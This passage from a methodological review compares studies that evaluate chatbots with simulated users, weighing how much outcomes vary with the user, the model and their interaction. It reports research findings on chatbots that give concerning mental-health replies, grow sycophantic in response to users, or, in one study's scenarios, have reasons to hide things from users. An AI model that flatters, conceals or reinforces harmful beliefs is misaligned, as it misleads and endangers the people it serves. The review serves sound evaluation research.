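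The study's main experiment also used only one user simulator, the same language model as the safest chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check for bias, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Claude again with GPT-5 as both simulator and judge. Claude's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.90, still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02. They conclude that the match between simulator and chatbot does not explain Claude's lead.

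This conclusion is too strong, because the 3.02 comes from the original experiment with a Claude simulator and a Claude judge. The other eight chatbots might also have scored differently with GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably still among the safer chatbots in the group, but only a rerun of all nine would show whether the order holds. Changing the simulator and judge separately would show which of them caused the increase.

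The choice of judge has less effect on the main results. GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 conversations, and its scores for overall mental-health risk correlated at 0.91 with those of Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate comparison, four of the tested chatbots also acted as judges, and they scored their own conversations 0.9 points lower on average than the other three judges did.

Weilnhammer and colleagues divided the variance and also tested the effect of changing single messages. They took conversations in which a chatbot had given a concerning reply, rewrote the preceding user message to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were less concerning. In a second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning for at least five more exchanges. A change on either side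 could therefore reduce the risk, which the similar variance shares for users and chatbots could not have shown on their own.

### Accepting an assistant's proposals

Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, tested assistants that offer help before the user asks. A simulated user works through phone apps screen by screen while the assistant watches. For example, if a roommate texts that they are out of soap, the assistant might propose adding it to the shopping list. The user can accept the proposal, reject it or look for more information first.

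In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini played the user for seven assistants, with each of 143 tasks run four times. It accepted 78.2% of the proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet but only 17.6% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. Success rates ranged from 3.0% for Gemma to 42.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the experiment used only one simulator, these differences combine each assistant's main effect with its interaction with GPT-5-mini.

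Nathani and colleagues therefore also varied the model that played the user, and they report that the assistants kept the same ranking. This makes the ranking more credible, but the choice of simulator could still have had a large effect on acceptance rates. They had told the simulated user to be strict and reject vague proposals. A more lenient simulator could raise every assistant's acceptance rate by 20 points without changing the order. The 78.2% is therefore Claude's result with this particular user, and may be a poor guide to how often other users would accept its proposals.

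A stable ranking doesn't rule out an interaction either. Another simulator could reduce Claude's lead over Gemma from 61 points to 20 without changing their order, and that would be a large interaction. Rankings are more informative when the assistants are close, but Claude and Gemini 3 Flash were so close (42.0% and 42.1% success, each with a standard error of 1.0 point) that their order could easily change even in a repeat with the same simulator.

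Repeated runs show how much of the outcome is chance. Claude succeeded at least once in four runs on 60.8% of the tasks and in all four on only 18.2%, so on about 43% of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

The simulated users did not differ in personality or in how much they trusted the assistant, a limitation that Nathani and colleagues acknowledge. Some real people would accept proposals without checking them, and others would reject help that came at the wrong moment. GPT-5 made a proposal in 28.1% of turns and Claude in 12.8%, so GPT-5 might suit people who welcome frequent suggestions and annoy those who don't. Detecting such an interaction would require simulated users with different levels of trust and patience.

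### Why the studies point in different directions

The table compares the four studies:

| Study | What the researchers scored | Differences between users | Differences between models | User-by-model interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Model's replies | Persona: just under 2% of variance; no separate share for escalation | Averages from 0.139 to 0.987 | Effects of escalation for each model, but no component; no persona-by-model term |
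| Yan and colleagues | User's messages | 17.8% to 52.9% across simulators | 32.2% to 35.4% | Tests of some interactions, but no component |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Model's behaviour | About 30% of variance | About 31% of variance | Tests of all interactions; about 11% by calculation |
| Nathani and colleagues | User's decisions and task success | One simulator in the main experiment | Acceptance from 17.6% to 78.2% | Only that the ranking held |

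Singh and colleagues mostly scored the model's messages and found large differences between models, while Yan and colleagues scored the user's messages and found large differences between user simulators. A language model's habits, such as how much it writes, affect its own messages directly and its partner's only indirectly. The claim that "the user matters more" is therefore incomplete without the outcome it applies to.

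The persona effects in CoMPASS and SIM-VAIL differ partly because the two studies define personas differently. The personas in CoMPASS differ in age, occupation and family situation, while separate instructions determine how attached they become. The user profiles in SIM-VAIL include psychiatric symptoms and what the person wants from the chatbot. Counting these as a factor separate from the profile would make the user share in SIM-VAIL look much smaller too.

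The models' ranking was most stable where their averages were far apart, as in CoMPASS. In SIM-VAIL, the calculated interaction is large enough to reverse some comparisons between models. The assistants in Yan and colleagues' study were so close on the main outcome that their ranking means little.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case, in which the choice of chatbot made almost no difference. They built simulated users from real Reddit users' posts and paired them with GPT-5 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. One group of simulated users was based on people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and the other on people who did not discuss mental health.

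A classifier scored delusion-related language from 0 to 1. The first group's conversations averaged between 0.72 and 0.75 with the three chatbots, and the second group's between 0.37 and 0.38. The gap between the groups was 0.38 with GPT-5, 0.34 with Llama and 0.37 with Qwen, so there was hardly any interaction between user group and chatbot. The gap was large partly because the study chose two such different groups.

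Changing how the chatbots responded had a large effect, even though choosing a different one of the three would have made almost no difference. In the first group, scores rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots. Shimgekar and colleagues then gave each chatbot the current score of the user's language and had it take the score into account when replying. With this change, scores fell by about 0.02 per turn.

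The size of user-by-model interactions is the least certain result. The 11% estimate from SIM-VAIL is based on deliberately difficult users, one main simulator and nine chatbots, and may not apply to ordinary conversations or other outcomes. Weilnhammer and colleagues, like Singh and colleagues, have published their transcripts and scores. Both datasets have repeats in every cell, so other researchers could estimate the interaction in each without running new conversations.

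## What studies with people add

Studies with people can show how much real users differ and whether simulated users respond to chatbots as those people would. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people each talked to four kinds of chatbot, and a language model then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant. On average, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same order as the people did. But after holding their own conversations, the simulated users predicted an individual's ranking less well than a rule that gives everyone the same ranking.

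### Four models side by side

The participants, who were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, had rated language models' replies about two years earlier in a study called PRISM. All four models in the new experiment were versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The *base* model was the ordinary small version. The *pooled* model was trained further on the PRISM ratings, and the *personalised* model had similar training but also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. The *prompted* model had no further training, but its instructions described the participant.

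Each participant talked to all four models about four topics: a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They sent the same opening message to every model, then continued in four side-by-side panels for at least two minutes, without knowing which model was which. They typically sent each model about three messages. This produced 8,473 conversations, which the participants rated from 0 to 100.

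| Model | Rating compared with the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +5.78 | 4.47 to 7.10 |
| Pooled | +4.33 | 3.00 to 5.65 |
| Prompted | −3.61 | −4.93 to −2.30 |

In the published analysis, the variance between participants is 144 and the residual variance is 476. The four model averages have a variance of about 18. Leaving aside topics and technical errors, differences between participants therefore account for about 23% of the variance in ratings, and differences between models account for about 3%. The model share is small partly because all four models are closely related.

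The user share is hard to interpret because each participant was also the judge. Someone who gives every chatbot a high score looks the same as someone who has good conversations with every chatbot. A separate analysis avoids this problem by having one language model grade all the replies. Differences between participants accounted for 27% of the variance in how sycophantic the replies were, after allowing for topic and for whether the model had further training. The models therefore behaved differently with different people, perhaps partly because people raised different subjects.

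Higher ratings did not always mean safer replies. The two models with further training were more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user, and participants tended to rate replies with these traits higher.

#### The missing interaction term

The rating analysis has a term for each participant but no user-by-model term, so its residual of 476 includes any interaction between user and model, along with chance and each person's reaction to particular topics. Participants ranked the prompted model above the personalised one in about 35% of trials, but this could reflect lasting differences in taste or just how those conversations went.

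The data could separate the two, because every participant talked to each model four times. The analysis would need two more terms:

rating ~ model + topic + (1|user) + (1|user:topic) + (1|user:model)

With 530 people, the standard error of the interaction component would be about 5, so the analysis would probably detect an interaction with a standard deviation of 4 points. The data are public, so anyone can run this analysis.

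The personalised model complicates the result because each participant talked to their own version of it, so any benefit from matching the model to the person is part of that model's main effect. The personalised model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, and the two did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. This suggests that adapting the model to each person in this way gained little, though a better method might gain more.

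Having participants talk to the models side by side makes comparison easy, but one conversation can affect the rating of another. When one model failed to produce its first reply, participants rated the other models 1.69 points higher, which is more than the gap between the personalised and pooled models. The pooled model had technical errors most often, and without a correction for errors, its advantage over the base model falls from 4.33 points to 2.26.

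### How people wrote to different models

A language model also graded six traits of the participants' messages on a scale from 1 to 10. Four, including sycophancy, did not differ significantly between models. The exceptions were self-disclosure, which ranged from 2.48 with the base model to 2.63 with the personalised one, and naturalness, which ranged from 7.23 to 7.33. Topic made a much larger difference, with self-disclosure averaging 1.80 when people chose their own subject and 2.88 when they discussed their values.

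*PRISM-X* concludes from these results that user behaviour is largely a property of the person. This is plausible for short conversations, but someone who talks to one companion chatbot for months has much more opportunity to adapt to it. The study's design also made differences between models hard to find. Each person sent the same opening message to all four models, and it made up about a third of their messages to each one. People who switch between panels every few seconds may also keep the same tone throughout. The statistical test did not account for the same people talking to every model, and this makes small differences harder to detect.

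### The simulated twin

To create the simulated users, the researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and what the participant had written about their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations on a topic and ranked the models. In the other, the researchers told it only the general topic, and it talked with all four models itself before ranking them.

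In both versions, the models' average standing in the simulated results closely matched the human results, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The version that held its own conversations also ranked the models in exactly the same order as the human results, while the other swapped the top two.

For individuals, the researchers used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. The table adds two comparisons calculated from the published rates at which participants preferred one model to another.

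| Compared with a participant's ranking | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Ranking by another participant chosen at random (calculated) | 0.04 |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 0.11 |
| The overall average ranking, used for everyone (calculated) | 0.18 |
| Simulated user, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings of the same conversations | 0.57 |

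The overall ranking agrees with a participant on about 59% of model pairs and disagrees on 41%, a difference of 0.18. A simulated user that held its own conversations did worse than the overall ranking, although it resembled its participant slightly more than a random other participant did. Simulated users did better when they read the real conversations, but some of that improvement may come from recognising replies that almost anyone would prefer.

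The results suggest that simulated users reproduce the models' main effects but largely miss what is specific to each person. Part of the reason is a bias towards whichever model came first in the prompt. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. Because the order was random, this bias cancels out in the average ranking, but it makes each individual ranking less accurate.

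The figure of 0.57 is too high a standard for simulated users that held their own conversations. It measures how well a participant's ratings and rankings of the same conversations agree, so a conversation that happened to go well or badly affects both. A fairer standard would be how well a person's rankings agree across separate conversations. If people's preferences hardly carried over from one conversation to the next, there would be little interaction for a simulator to miss. The gap between 0.22 and 0.57 is better evidence because GPT-4o and the participant judged the same conversations, though some of what GPT-4o missed may be reactions to those particular conversations rather than a lasting preference for one model.

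#### Sycophancy from turn to turn

The simulated users were much more sycophantic than the people they represented, averaging 3.41 out of 10 compared with 1.18. The researchers then measured how each side's sycophancy related to what the other side wrote next, after controlling for the other side's previous score.

| One more point of sycophancy in | Predicted change with people | Predicted change with simulated users |
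|---|---|---|
| The model's reply | User's next message: +0.057 | User's next message: +0.057 |
| The user's message | Model's next reply: +0.151 | Model's next reply: −0.084 |

In conversations with people, more sycophancy from either side predicted slightly more from the other. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. Attempts to build a relationship followed a similar pattern. The model responded in kind when people made them but pulled back when simulated users did.

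These estimates cover only the two models with further training, in conversations with at least three user messages. They are also observational, because nobody randomly varied how sycophantic users were. The difference in direction may partly reflect the initial level of sycophancy. People received the lowest possible sycophancy score in 90% of conversations, so the human estimate depends on the few users who offered some praise. A model might respond warmly to occasional praise but hold back when praise is constant. Either way, a test with very flattering simulated users could underestimate how sycophantic a model becomes in long conversations with people.

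### Personality in simulations and in people

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, compared the importance of users and AI systems more directly. Their five scenarios were two job negotiations and three conversations in which the AI had a reason to hide something from the user. They varied five attributes of the AI, such as its warmth and its transparency (whether it showed the user its reasoning). The simulated users were high or low in extraversion and in agreeableness.

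One paper concludes that personality mattered most in 2,000 simulated conversations, while the AI's attributes mattered most in conversations with 290 people. The personality finding applies mainly to the simulated job negotiations. In simulations where the AI was selling a product, its transparency had the strongest effects.

The number of simulations is unclear. Five scenarios, five AI settings, four personality types and ten conversations per combination make 1,000, not 2,000. The most likely explanation is that every AI setting was run both with and without visible reasoning, which would double the total.

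The comparison with people has larger problems. Each person took part in one scenario with one version of the AI, so the study cannot separate a user effect from an interaction. It can only compare the AI's attributes with two measured personality traits, and people differ in many other ways.

Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low in agreeableness, including just 2 of the 58 in one scenario. A comparison between 2 people and 56 has a standard error of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could miss even a large effect. Extraversion was more evenly spread, with 118 people high and 172 low, and its effects were also weaker than those of the AI's attributes. But Cohen and colleagues divided people at the midpoint of a questionnaire scale, so both groups could include people close to average, whereas they had instructed the simulated users to be clearly high or low.

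GPT-4o also played both sides of every simulated conversation, so the strong personality effects may be specific to how GPT-4o acts out personas or responds to itself. The statistical method did not include significance tests, and with only 58 people per scenario, chance could easily produce some large effects. The study is therefore weak evidence that real users matter less than the AI they talk to, and better evidence that simulated personality can mislead researchers, because a simulator that exaggerates its persona would produce the same pattern.

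People and language-model judges also differed in the study. In two of the three scenarios with something to hide, showing the AI's reasoning to real users raised the judge's rating of the AI's truthfulness but lowered the users' rating. Seeing the AI's motives may have made people trust it less even when it was more open.

### Answers that follow the persona too closely

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) provides more direct evidence of exaggerated personas. They took 14,000 people from a survey in 28 European countries and described each of them to two language models, which then answered 15 attitude questions in that person's place. The table sets the total variance of the people's answers to 1, and its last column is an approximation calculated from the published shares.

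| | Variance explained by the persona | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The persona explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Overall, the differences between personas were therefore about 1.6 to 1.8 times too large on the answer scale. But the simulated answers varied too little among people with similar descriptions. The correlation between a simulated answer and the real person's answer was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

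Repeating the same question did not restore the missing variety. Variation between repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation among people that the persona did not explain. Some of that human variation comes from people answering surveys inconsistently, but much of it probably reflects things the descriptions left out.

If conversations work the same way, a crossed study with simulated users will exaggerate the effects of traits in the persona, such as loneliness, and miss differences between people who share those traits. Its estimate of the user component could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which error is larger. Suchecki and Florès point out that longer personas may not help, because the added details can make answers more predictable without making them more like those of the person being simulated.

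When GPT-4o played the users in *PRISM-X*, different users' messages were also much more alike than those of different people, especially about emotional wellbeing. The simulated users favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, and never raised some sensitive subjects that people did, including abortion and immigration to the UK. A model that handles those subjects badly could therefore look safe in the simulation.

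### Success rates and what people can do alone

Simulated users can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.2 acted as a customer-service agent and succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

A simulator that produces a lower success rate is not necessarily more realistic. Four simulators trained to imitate people gave rates below 63.6%, but probably because they struggled to follow the task instructions. When the prompt described the known differences between simulators and people, GPT-5-mini became more human-like in some respects, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

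The study of people shows that success rates from simulations can be too high. But it used only one agent, as did *Lost in Simulation*, so it doesn't show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly. For example, a simulator might help agents that need complete information at the start more than agents that ask good questions, which could reverse their ranking.

When people use a chatbot, their success on a task also depends on what they could have done without it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that many studies compare people working alone with people who have AI help. They argue that this comparison cannot show whether the AI adds to the person's ability, replaces it, or combines with it to produce something neither could achieve alone.

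A crossed study can go further by having each person do similar tasks alone as well as with several models. Suppose two people get these scores:

| | Alone | With model X | With model Y | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 70 | 80 | 84 | 12 |
| Second person | 40 | 72 | 60 | 26 |

The first person averages 82 with the models and the second averages 66, so the first has the higher user effect. But the second gains more than twice as much from using a chatbot. The second also gains most from X, while the first does better with Y. Without scores from each person working alone, the user effect would mix ability at the task with ability to use a chatbot. Those scores are hard to get from simulated users, because a language model playing a beginner still has its own knowledge and may not convincingly work at a beginner's level.

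### When simulated users are enough

Simulated users are good enough for a first comparison of models, especially when the differences are large. They also help test the procedure, find possible failures to investigate, and check whether a change to a model has a large effect. Suchecki and Florès support using simulated survey answers to explore broad patterns, but not to stand in for particular people.

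A study needs people if it is meant to show how much users differ, how strongly a trait such as loneliness affects the outcome, or whether different users need different models. It also needs people if the actual level of success or risk matters, for example when an operator must keep harmful conversations below a fixed limit.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. The smaller study can check a simulated user-by-model interaction only if each person uses every model and repeats the test with each one.

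For example, 100 people could each have two conversations with each of four models, for a total of 800. At the pace of Seshadri and colleagues' study, each person's eight conversations would take 70 to 80 minutes, perhaps over two sessions. If the components matched the running example, the interaction component of 20 would have a standard error of about 7, which is precise enough to detect the interaction but not to measure its size closely. Simulated users given the same participants' profiles could then talk to the same four models, and the researcher could compare the two sets of components directly.
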